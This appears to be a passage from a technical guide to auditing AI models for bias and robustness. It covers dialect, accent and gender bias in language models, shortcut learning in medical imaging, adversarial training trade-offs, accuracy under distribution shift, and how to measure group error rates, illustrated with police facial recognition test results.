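If a model's dialect bias is large enough to change who gets a flat, a big enough test of its actual decisions will detect it. Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that ordinary tests of a model's outputs will not catch this bias, because it lies in the probabilities the model assigns to words. That seems too strong, though output tests can miss some bias. Suppose a model gives "reliable" a probability of 30% for one dialect and 20% for another, but "friendly" is the most likely word for both. A tester who reads only the top word sees no difference. Testers can find smaller effects with fewer cases by measuring probabilities, but they cannot tell from probabilities alone whether anyone would be refused a flat.

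Abdullah also reasons that any difference must come from dialect because the sentences mean the same. This reasoning is only as reliable as the translations, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how much poor translation might matter. It compared the sentiment labels that six models gave to posts in African American English, to the same posts translated into Standard American English, and to those translations translated back into African American English. It then kept only the posts for which both African American versions got the same label. Even among these, the label differed between dialects for 13% to 48% of posts, depending on the model. Between 82% and 95% of the original disagreement remained, so poor translation explained little of it.

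How a test presents cases also affects how much bias it detects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when models judged two tweets together than when they judged each one alone, and still more when the prompt named the dialects. A landlord who asks a model to choose between applicants should therefore test it on pairs of applicants. GPT-5 and Llama models also rated speakers of German dialects less favourably than speakers of Standard German, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025).

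Larger models may do better on some tasks. *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) tested four models on hate speech detection and found that the larger ones were more robust. Dialect features changed the models' answers more often than explicit statements of the speaker's identity did.

### Accent

Some models take recorded speech directly, so a tester can keep the words constant and change only the voice. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) did this with cloned voices in six accents and compared the quality of three models' advice. Replies to speakers with Eastern European accents won 31.6% of head-to-head comparisons and lost to replies to speakers with every other accent. But 88% of the comparisons of respectfulness were ties, so a test for insulting language would miss that some speakers got less helpful advice.

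Results vary with the task. In one set of recordings from 24 speakers, *VIBE* (2026) found that accent changed models' answers most when they gave advice (8.25 on its scale) and least when they reviewed job candidates (1.97). *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested speech models on general-knowledge questions in English, Chinese and Korean and found that the models were relatively robust to differences between speakers. Accent probably matters less when a question has one correct answer than when a speaker asks for advice.

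Many interview tools convert speech to text before scoring it, which is another possible source of bias. Leading transcription software makes many more mistakes with Black speakers than with white speakers, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). A scoring model may then give a good answer a low score because the transcript is garbled, even if the model shows no bias on correct transcripts. To detect this, testers have to run recordings of real speakers through the whole process, from transcription to final score.

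### Comparing outcomes by group

Testers can compare outcomes between groups without knowing which proxy is responsible for a disparity. They find out which group each person belongs to, calculate each group's selection rate, and check whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. This captures the combined effect of all proxies, including unsuspected ones, and works even when the vendor keeps the model secret. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that this method has exposed racial disparities in commercial hiring algorithms.

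A gap in outcomes does not reveal its cause, since the groups may differ in ways that are relevant to the decision. Testers therefore often repeat the comparison among similar people, but they have to choose carefully which characteristics those people should share. In the district example, the gap between A and B is zero among residents of the same district, because the rule rejects everyone in one district and nobody elsewhere. Controlling for district therefore hides the discrimination that the test was supposed to find. It is safer to control only for inputs that the owner can justify on other grounds.

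Equal selection rates can also hide bias. Suppose 50% of applicants from B and 40% from A are qualified, and a model selects 40% of each group, all of them qualified. The model has rejected one in five qualified applicants from B and none from A.

If a person makes the final decision, the tester should compare those decisions across groups, as well as the model's scores. In a University of Washington experiment, 528 people chose between job candidates. They showed little bias when they worked alone, but when they received biased recommendations from a simulated AI, their choices mirrored that bias.

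### Why the direction of bias varies

Language models favour women in many recent tests that use names and pronouns. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study by Rozado in which all 22 models tested favoured female names across 70 professions, and another study, with about 361,000 evaluations, in which women got higher scores. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), Wang and colleagues tested ten models on real CVs and found that seven were biased against men in at least one industry.

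Other tests found bias in the opposite direction. In an earlier University of Washington study, three models that ranked CVs favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues found that the favoured group depended on the model. Among the top tenth of CVs, white women were the most common group 48% of the time with one of Cohere's models but 5% of the time with one of Mistral's, which favoured white men. The researchers could not explain the difference without details of how the companies had trained the models.

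A single model can favour different groups on different questions. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven older models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, the same 120 CVs with different names or pronouns. Across all models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with identical CVs. Yet most models recommended lower pay for women. The pay gap was under 3 cents in the dollar across all industries and was largest for consulting jobs, at 11 cents.

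Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that models overcompensate when their answer to a question might draw an accusation of bias. This would fit the dialect results, in which the models expressed positive stereotypes when race was explicit and negative ones when it was only implied. The speculation does not easily explain the lower pay, because the models received the same names and pronouns with both questions.

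The prompt also affects bias. Karvonen and Marks produced bias in previously unbiased models by adding details about the employer, and *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* suggests that gendered wording in a job advert may affect the direction of the bias. Gerszberg and colleagues asked models to uphold diversity and equity, or to give reasons, but neither request consistently reduced bias. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate.

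An employer therefore cannot use published results to predict which group its own system will favour. It has to test the exact model, prompt and question it will use, and test again when any of them changes. A system that favours women is no safer in law than one that favours men if it leads the employer to reject a better-qualified man.

### Whether to give the model the attribute

People have long disputed whether models should be given protected attributes. Those in favor argue that models can often infer the attribute anyway, so it should be an explicit input where this improves decisions. In the hospital example, group B received less care for the same need, so a patient whose care costs 7,700 a year has 7.7 units of need in group A but 11 in group B. A model that estimates need from past costs alone must give both patients the same score. If group is also an input, the model can give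 the sicker patient, from group B, a higher score.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed the COMPAS reoffending score to take sex into account because doing so made the score more accurate. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex tends to overstate women's risk.

The legal objection to using group membership as an input is that EU law treats lowering a score because of ethnic origin as direct discrimination, even if it makes the model more accurate. In its 2011 *Test-Achats* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice also struck down an exemption that had let insurers use statistics to charge men and women different premiums. The ethical objection is that people are penalised for how others behave on average. A man who will never reoffend gets a higher risk score because other men do, and he can do nothing about it.

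Whether a model should use group membership depends largely on the label it learns from. In the recruiting example, a model that knew the group would have rejected everyone from group B, because it was learning from biased decisions. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, using race did not make up for the incomplete labels behind the diabetes scores. The case for using the attribute is strongest when the label is sound and the decision offers help, and weakest when the label reflects past prejudice and the decision imposes a penalty.

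A compromise is to use the attribute in training but not in decisions. In the recruiting example, a model trained on both group and district would learn that district makes no difference within either group. If the employer then entered the same group for every applicant, everyone would get the same score and the gap would disappear. With real data, the gap would rarely disappear completely, because district usually helps predict the outcome even within a group.

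An owner who keeps the attribute out of the model still needs it for some tests. Paired tests don't require it, but attribute recovery requires it for a sample of people, and comparing outcomes requires it for everyone compared. The owner can store it in a separate file that only testers may open.

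## Checking whether accuracy rests on patterns that will not last

A model trained on sound labels, with no proxy for race or sex, can still fail people outside its development data if it relies on a shortcut. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the development data but has no lasting connection with the label. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a model may label any animal on grass a cow if most photos of cows show pasture and most photos of camels show sand. Many researchers call such patterns spurious correlations. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the main causes of distribution shift.

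### How training rewards a shortcut

Suppose a model reads scans for a disease that half of all patients have. Staff put a mark on some scans, and in the development data the mark agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases, meaning it is present on an ill patient's scan or absent from a healthy patient's. The real clinical sign agrees with the diagnosis in 85% of cases. A model that relies on the mark is therefore 95% accurate and one that relies on the sign is 85% accurate, so a team that ranks models by accuracy will choose the first.

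A model that uses both clues does no better. If the mark and the sign err independently, they disagree in 18.5% of cases:

Mark right, sign wrong: 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25%

Mark wrong, sign right: 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%

When they disagree, the mark is right 77% of the time (14.25 / 18.5), so the most accurate rule always follows the mark. More data from the same hospital would not change this.

At a second hospital, staff use marks for another purpose, and a mark agrees with the diagnosis only half the time.

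| Accuracy | Model relying on the mark | Model relying on the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Original hospital, all patients | 95% | 85% |
| Original hospital, the 5% whose mark misleads | 0% | 85% |
| Second hospital | 50% | 85% |

A test set from the original hospital gives no warning, because the mark works there too.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a skin cancer diagnostic model that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Other medical models have relied on hospital-specific tags on X-rays, according to Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*.

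A model that follows the ink mark repeats the doctor's suspicion, so it fails the patients whose doctor was wrong, who most needed a second opinion. This would be a drawback even if the hospital's routines never changed, although there would then be a case for keeping the mark, since it produces 5 errors per 100 patients and the sign produces 15.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes this as a conflict between accuracy on fixed data and steady performance when the data changes. A model is most accurate on fixed data when it uses every pattern that predicts the label, but to perform steadily it must ignore the patterns that change. The paper proposes relying on inputs that cause the outcome. Scans do not fit that rule neatly, because the disease causes the sign seen on the scan. For scans, it is more useful to check whether the link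 between disease and sign stays the same from one hospital to the next.

Models can also learn a shortcut when the real pattern would be enough. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed this mathematically for simple models on easy tasks. The problem persists in recent systems. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested models that learn to classify sounds from one or five examples per class, and found that their accuracy fell steadily as the background noise became more misleading.

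### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy hides the patients whose mark misleads. To make them visible, a tester can sort cases by label and shortcut, which here gives four groups: ill patients with and without a mark, and healthy patients with and without one. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group the model does worst:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of P(prediction is correct | g)

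It is 0% for the model that relies on the mark, because that model misses every ill patient without a mark and flags every healthy patient with a mark as ill. It is 85% for the model that relies on the sign.

Although such groups are not demographic, a shortcut can easily produce a demographic gap. Suppose doctors recognise the disease less reliably in group B, which makes up 10% of patients, so the mark agrees with the diagnosis for 77% of B and 97% of A. The model that relies on the mark is still 95% accurate on average, but it is now 20 percentage points less accurate for B than for A. If the sign is equally reliable in both groups, the model that relies on it has no gap. That model is 8 points more accurate than the first for B, but 12 points less accurate for A.

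Testers need a large test set to measure accuracy on scans with a misleading mark. In a test set of 1,000 scans, only about 50 have such a mark, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 19 percentage points for accuracy on them.

### Equal test accuracy, different behaviour

Suppose instead that the mark and the sign each agree with the diagnosis in 90% of cases. A model that relies on either one alone scores 90% on the test set, but at the second hospital the model that relies on the mark scores 50%, while the one that relies on the sign still scores 90%. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. Which model the developer gets then depends partly on chance. In the original example, a developer who optimises accuracy gets a model that relies on the mark every time they run the training.

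D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by repeatedly training the same model and changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. They trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Performance varied more between versions on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two versions had almost identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital with that camera would have got different risk estimates depending on which version the developer shipped.

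The same experiment with a skin-condition model gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but the variation looked larger than chance would explain only for type IV, which is fairly dark (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory.

The researchers found larger differences in language models. They trained 100 versions of BERT, a model now several generations old, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. They then measured the correlation between each version's tendency to link professions with women or men and US employment figures. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions used gender as a shortcut much more than others with almost the same accuracy.

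When underspecification leaves a developer with many equally accurate models, choosing one that avoids the shortcut need not reduce accuracy on familiar data. But the developer has to test for the shortcut, because all of these models score equally well on the standard test set.

### Looking for a shortcut

The most direct check is a paired test, like the ones that change the name on a CV. Here, the tester adds the mark to a scan or erases it. Surner and colleagues measure the share of pairs in which the model's answer differs. This disagreement rate is 100% for a model that relies only on the mark and 0% for one that ignores it. Buyers can run this test without access to the model's internals.

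But the tester has to suspect the mark first, and some patterns are invisible to people. For example, models can infer race from chest X-rays through features that no human has identified. A developer who doesn't suspect a particular pattern can retrain the model with several random seeds and compare the versions on data from a new place. If they disagree much more there than on familiar data, accuracy on the test set doesn't determine how the model will behave elsewhere. Agreement doesn't rule out a problem, since all the versions may rely on the same shortcut.

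Some tools are designed to estimate accuracy on new data without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such tools and found that they failed on datasets with strong shortcuts, though they worked much better on groups without them. A buyer should therefore not accept such an estimate in place of labelled cases from the new setting.

### Resistance to deliberate changes

A vendor who calls a model "robust" may mean something unrelated to hospitals or populations. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) distinguish two properties in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. Adversarial robustness is resistance to small, deliberate changes to the input, such as an unnoticeable alteration to a photo that makes the model misread it. Distribution robustness is steady performance under distribution shift.

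Developers usually seek adversarial robustness through adversarial training. At each step, the algorithm looks for the small change δ that does the most damage to the current model f, and then trains the model on the altered input:

minimise the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

ε limits the size of the change. In a typical experiment, each colour value in an image can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

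*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that this kind of robustness can reduce accuracy even in a simple setting. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives a numerical version in which the label y is +1 or −1. One strong input equals y in 90% of cases and −y in the rest. There are also d weak inputs, each with mean 10y/√d and standard deviation 1.

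With 10,000 weak inputs, each is 0.1 × y on average, so a single one barely helps predict the label. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is ten standard deviations from zero, and a model that uses this average is almost always right. If an attacker moves every input by 0.2 in the wrong direction, the average becomes about −0.1 × y, and the same model is almost always wrong. The strong input only moves from 1 to 0.8 and keeps its sign. A model that uses it alone is therefore 90% accurate with or without the attack, which is about 10 points below the accuracy of the first model when there is no attack.

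The weak inputs in this example have a real connection with the label, so they are not shortcuts. If that connection holds at a new hospital, the model that averages them will be almost perfect there too. Giving them up makes sense only if somebody has both a motive and a way to tamper with the inputs. The effect on accuracy may also depend on the amount of data. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) concludes from earlier studies that adversarial robustness may raise accuracy when the training set is small and is likely to lower it when the set is large.

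Zhang and colleagues located the trade-off by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

error under attack = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of cases that the model gets right but could get wrong after a small change. Moving the model's dividing line away from a crowded area reduces this error but may leave more unaltered cases on the wrong side.

Xu, Liu and colleagues found in *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) that adversarial training affects some classes much more than others. They used a standard collection of small photos divided equally into ten classes.

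| Class | Ordinary error, normal training | Ordinary error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |

After normal training, the attack fooled the model on every image in all four classes. Adversarial training protected the model on most car images but few cat images, and the gap between cat and car error rates on unattacked images grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. But both error rates roughly tripled, so these figures alone might show only that the model became worse overall.

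Xu and colleagues analysed a simple case with two equally common classes, one of which was more spread out and so harder to recognise. They proved that adversarial training moves the dividing line further into the harder class. This raises the harder class's error and lowers the easier class's error, so the effect is not just a general decline in accuracy. The classes are kinds of object, not groups of people, but the result would matter for fairness if, for example, one group of patients mostly had the form of a disease that is harder to recognise.

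Later researchers confirmed the problem and had limited success in fixing it. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes another study that found gaps between classes. In that study, giving some classes more weight in training reduced overall performance. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reported a significant improvement from a different method, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still described the fairness of such models as unsatisfactory.

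In 2026, Wang and colleagues still listed unfairness among the known drawbacks of adversarial training. They studied whether such training makes a model rely more on shortcuts, but did not remeasure the gaps between classes. Earlier research had found that adversarial training often increases this reliance. Their mathematics and simulations show that when the shortcut is only moderately reliable, training with small changes to every input can instead reduce the model's dependence on it. With a very reliable shortcut, this happened only when the real pattern was easy to learn. Since all the data were artificial, a developer cannot assume that adversarial training will help or harm a minority in a real dataset.

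### Whether accuracy carries over to new data

In the best-known evidence, models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on new data too, although the scan example suggests that high accuracy on familiar data should be a warning sign. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on image tasks and measured each one's accuracy on both kinds of data. On most tasks, after a standard rescaling, the results lay close to a rising straight line. Most models lost some accuracy on new data, but their ranking hardly changed.

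One of these tasks bears directly on fairness. The researchers tested models on satellite images from 2002 to 2013, then on images from 2016 to 2018, where they counted only the region of the world in which each model did worst. Across 162 models, accuracy on the earlier images explained 98% of the variation in this worst-region accuracy. A team that chose the most accurate model on the earlier images would therefore also have chosen one of the best for the worst-off region.

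Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, also found that careful ordinary training matched or beat methods designed for new settings on seven datasets. *Domain Generalization: A Tale of Two ERMs* argues that this finding comes mainly from datasets in which the link between inputs and outcomes stays the same. That link changes when the meaning of a mark changes.

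Miller and colleagues' mathematical model of the straight line also suggests when to expect exceptions. In their model, the data shift in a random direction, unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. When there are many inputs, such a shift harms all classifiers predictably. If someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction instead, the straight-line relation can break down. A hospital that uses marks differently could have the same effect unintentionally, because it changes the input on which one model relies.

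Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Models that detect tumours in tissue images all had 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, but scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new one. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. A buyer at the new hospital could hardly have used the 95% figure to predict how well a model would work there.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports real datasets on which models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. On such datasets, a team that selects models by their accuracy on familiar data will miss the ones that do best on new data.

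Sanyal, Hu and colleagues deliberately created such a reversal in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024). They trained over 400 models on satellite images whose region could serve as a shortcut to the label, and they randomly corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5. Among models that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data. When the labels were clean, the relation was positive despite the shortcut. It was also positive, though weaker, when labels were corrupted but training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong ones.

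Sanyal and colleagues argue that a model can memorise a wrong label only by using irrelevant details. Relying on those details does little harm on familiar data but causes errors when the details change. A larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise, so in their simulations more data raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on new data. Few real datasets have as many random errors as the simulated ones, but the results are a reason not to assume that a very large dataset protects against shortcuts.

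In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined whether average results hide cases where more accurate models do worse. They trained 1,800 models to detect any abnormality in chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. The models' accuracy on X-rays from the original four collections had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on all 71,433 new X-rays. An algorithm then searched for the subset of new X-rays with the lowest correlation. In a subset of 55,000, more than three-quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest area.

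The size of the largest subset with a clear reversal (a correlation below −0.3) varied widely between tasks.

| Task | New cases | Largest subset with a clear reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, abnormal or not | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Tissue images from one new hospital, tumour or not | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 |

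To check that the reversal was not just a product of the search, Salaudeen and colleagues used some models to choose the subset and others to measure the correlation. The reversal was weaker, but still present, when the two sets of models had entirely different designs. The subset was not simply the hardest cases, since the most frequently misclassified ones showed a correlation near zero. Both steps used the same images, however, so the result does not show how many of a hospital's future patients would be affected. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, a hospital that finds such a subset can use it to improve the model.

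*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, which Salaudeen also worked on, explains the straight lines differently. It argues that most popular test collections leave out the changes that would make a shortcut fail, so they cannot show the harm it does. A better test would use a natural break in the data, such as one caused by a pandemic. On this view, Miller and colleagues measured a real regularity, but mostly under shifts where shortcuts still work.

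Newer models trained on both images and text are harder to judge. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models without further training, the correlations on the selected subsets were positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because the models may have seen all of these public images in training, or none. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* raises the same concern about training data collected from the web.

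### When more accuracy helps everyone

Whether a gain in accuracy helps everyone depends on where it comes from. Suppose an early version of the scan model follows the mark in a random half of cases and the sign in the other half. One update follows the mark in 70% of cases. Another still follows the mark in half of cases but reads the sign better, so the sign gives the right answer in 89% of cases instead of 85%.

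| Accuracy | Early version | Update that uses the mark more | Update that reads the sign better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| Patients whose mark is right | 92.5% | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| Patients whose mark misleads | 42.5% | 25.5% | 44.5% |
| Second hospital | 67.5% | 60.5% | 69.5% |

The two updates have the same accuracy in the developer's test, but only one helps every group and the second hospital. This may also explain why studies disagree. If the models in a study differ mainly in how well they detect real signs, their accuracy on familiar and new data will rise together. If they differ mainly in how much they use a shortcut that later fails, accuracy on familiar data will rise as accuracy on new data falls.

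The conflict is real when a shortcut predicts the label better than the lasting patterns do but later stops working, or never worked for some group. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found this conflict in two models that answer questions about images. Adding more shortcut cases to the extra training data made the models better at such cases and worse at ordinary ones.

Before accepting an update, a team should therefore compare the old and new versions both overall and on scans where a known shortcut misleads the model. With only 50 such scans, the team could easily miss a fall from 42.5% to 25.5%. It can collect more, or create them by adding or erasing marks on existing scans.

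If the team has to choose between the mark and the sign, the mark gives higher accuracy only while it agrees with the diagnosis in more than 85% of cases. A hospital that controls how its staff mark scans might be able to guarantee that level of agreement, but a vendor selling to many hospitals cannot.

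## Measuring errors group by group

A team that has checked the label, the proxies and the likely shortcuts still has to count the model's mistakes separately for each group. It chooses the groups, picks the type of error that causes the harm, sets the decision threshold, calculates each group's error rate with a margin of error, and compares the rates. It should make the first three choices before seeing any results, because a team that makes them afterwards can often find a combination that makes the model look fair.

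### Choosing groups and their intersections

Testing by subgroup became standard after *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined three commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photo. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one existing test collection and 86.2% of another, so average accuracy on either was a poor measure of how well a system worked for people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection and grouped people by both skin type and sex. The highest error rate among the three systems was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The method is still used, although those systems are long out of date.

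A recent official test shows why the combination of attributes matters. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates software that British police use to compare a photo of an unknown suspect with photos of people they have arrested. A false positive here is a search that returns a match although the person is not in the database. At one setting, the rates were:

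| False positive rate | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The gap in false matches between women and men comes from Black women, so a test by sex alone would wrongly suggest that women in general face more false matches. Among Asian people, men had the higher rate, though that difference may be due to chance.

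Combining two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands gives 40 groups, many of them tiny. The team should list in advance the groups it has reason to worry about, such as patients whose hospital uses an older scanner.

### Choosing the error and the threshold

A fairness test should compare groups on the error that harms the people being judged. In disease screening that is usually a false negative, and in a fraud investigation a false positive. In a police facial recognition search, a false positive puts at risk the person whose custody photo the software wrongly returns, not the person in the submitted photo. The National Physical Laboratory nevertheless grouped false positives by the person in the submitted photo, which is a reasonable approximation because most wrong candidates belong to the same group as that person.

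The software returns only photos whose similarity score exceeds a threshold, and the measured gaps depend heavily on where the police set it.

| Threshold | Correct matches returned | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
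| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

As the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the gap between the false positive rates for Asian and white people grows from 4 to 32 percentage points, while the ratio between them shrinks from 100 to less than 4. Someone could therefore make the bias look larger or smaller by choosing which measure to report. A letter from a UK Parliament committee repeats the campaign group Liberty's statement that, at certain settings, a false positive is 100 times more likely for Asian faces than for white ones. That figure matches the table, but the standard error of the 0.04% rate for white people is as large as the rate itself, so the true ratio could be very different. Reporting both rates is more informative than reporting only their ratio or difference.

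Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives in this test but created a gap between groups in correct matches. The software then returned the correct match for 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people. A missed match can help a guilty suspect, but it can also leave a crime unsolved or a missing person unidentified.

A comparison of error rates is useful only at the threshold the owner will use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In the table, that rate fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false positive rates differ most between groups. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

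### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose a model finds 90% of true cases in group A and 80% in group B, with 50 true cases in each. The usual 95% margin of error for the difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ cases, is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

50 cases in each: 1.96 × √(0.09/50 + 0.16/50) = 13.9 points

500 cases in each: 1.96 × √(0.09/500 + 0.16/500) = 4.4 points

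With 50 cases in each group, the interval for the gap runs from −4 to 24 points. The test is inconclusive, because the data are consistent with both equal performance and a gap of 24 points. With 500 cases in each group, the interval runs from about 6 to 14 points, so the model almost certainly does worse in group B.

The numbers in this formula are true cases, not people tested. If 5% of people have the disease and group B is 2% of the population, a random sample has to include 50,000 people to provide 50 true cases from B. Adding cases from the large group barely narrows the margin, which is still 11 points with 5,000 true cases from A and 50 from B. The tester therefore has to recruit deliberately from the small group. The National Physical Laboratory did this, and Black people made up 28% of its volunteers, compared with 4% of the population of England and Wales.

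The laboratory ran 3,914 searches to measure false positives, but they used photos of only 401 people, including 60 Black women. If every search were independent, the standard error of the 9.9% false positive rate for Black women would be about 1.2 percentage points. The laboratory reports 2.6, presumably because false positives tend to cluster in photos of the same person, so the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 15%.

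A tester who cannot find more cases should report the whole confidence interval. A model that misses none of 50 true cases could still have a false negative rate of up to about 6%. The National Physical Laboratory's own rules are too lenient about this uncertainty. They count a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, and a smaller test is less likely to find a significant difference. At a threshold of 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, but the laboratory judged the differences at this setting too small to be significant. A stricter rule would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and pass the system only if the whole confidence interval for the gap falls within that limit.

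### False alarms from testing many groups

When there is no real difference between groups, a test at the 95% level still raises a false alarm one time in 20. A team that compares 40 such groups with everyone else should expect about two false alarms, and if the tests are independent, it has an 87% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Singling out the group with the highest measured error rate also tends to overstate the problem. If the true false negative rate is 20% in all 40 groups and each has 50 actual positive cases, the highest measured rate will typically be above 30%.

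The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 40 tests, each difference must be significant at 0.125%, which makes the margins about 65% wider. In the example with 500 cases per group, the margin grows from 4.4 to 7.2 points, and the 10-point gap is still significant. With smaller samples, the correction can hide real gaps. The National Physical Laboratory cited this risk as a drawback of such corrections and decided that it did not need one.

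The report makes 12 main comparisons, so the corrected limit is 0.42%. Its main findings, the differences between ethnic groups and between Black women and Black men, would have passed. Their p-values are all below 0.1%, meaning that chance alone would produce differences that large less than once in 1,000 tests. The overall gap between women and men, with a p-value of 2.5%, would not have passed. A team can avoid much of this problem by testing a few groups it named in advance and checking any other suspicious gap on new cases.

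### Face recognition in use

The laboratory's figures may understate how often false matches happen in practice. Its test database held about 180,000 photos, while police search about 19 million. A larger database is more likely to contain a lookalike. The volunteers' photos were also generally of good quality, unlike many stills from security cameras.

The laboratory's test used equal numbers of photos from each group in the database, but police do not submit equal numbers. The laboratory therefore recalculated who the software would wrongly return if submitted photos matched national arrest figures. White men account for 69% of arrests but would be only 29% of the top wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men account for 7% of arrests and would be 27% of the wrong candidates. Black women's share of the wrong candidates would drop to 9%, from 37% with equal numbers of photos. The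 mix of people police search for can affect who comes under suspicion more than the software's bias does.

In the United States, NIST tests algorithms that decide whether two photos show the same person. *FRTE Demographics* explains that NIST gives each algorithm one threshold, set to produce 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. NIST then measures the false match rate in 50 groups, which combine five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. False match rates differ between groups even when the photos are excellent, and one possible cause is a lack of people from some groups in the training data. Missed matches depend more on photo quality, which suffers when dark skin is poorly lit. A better camera may therefore reduce missed matches without reducing false ones much.

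*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that NIST found differences between groups in most algorithms in 2019, and that these differences persist in NIST's September 2026 results.

The Home Office has bought a replacement for the British software and says it can run at settings with no significant variation between groups, though whether a difference counts as significant depends partly on the size of the test. The Home Office also relies on trained staff to check every match. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

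### When nobody recorded group membership

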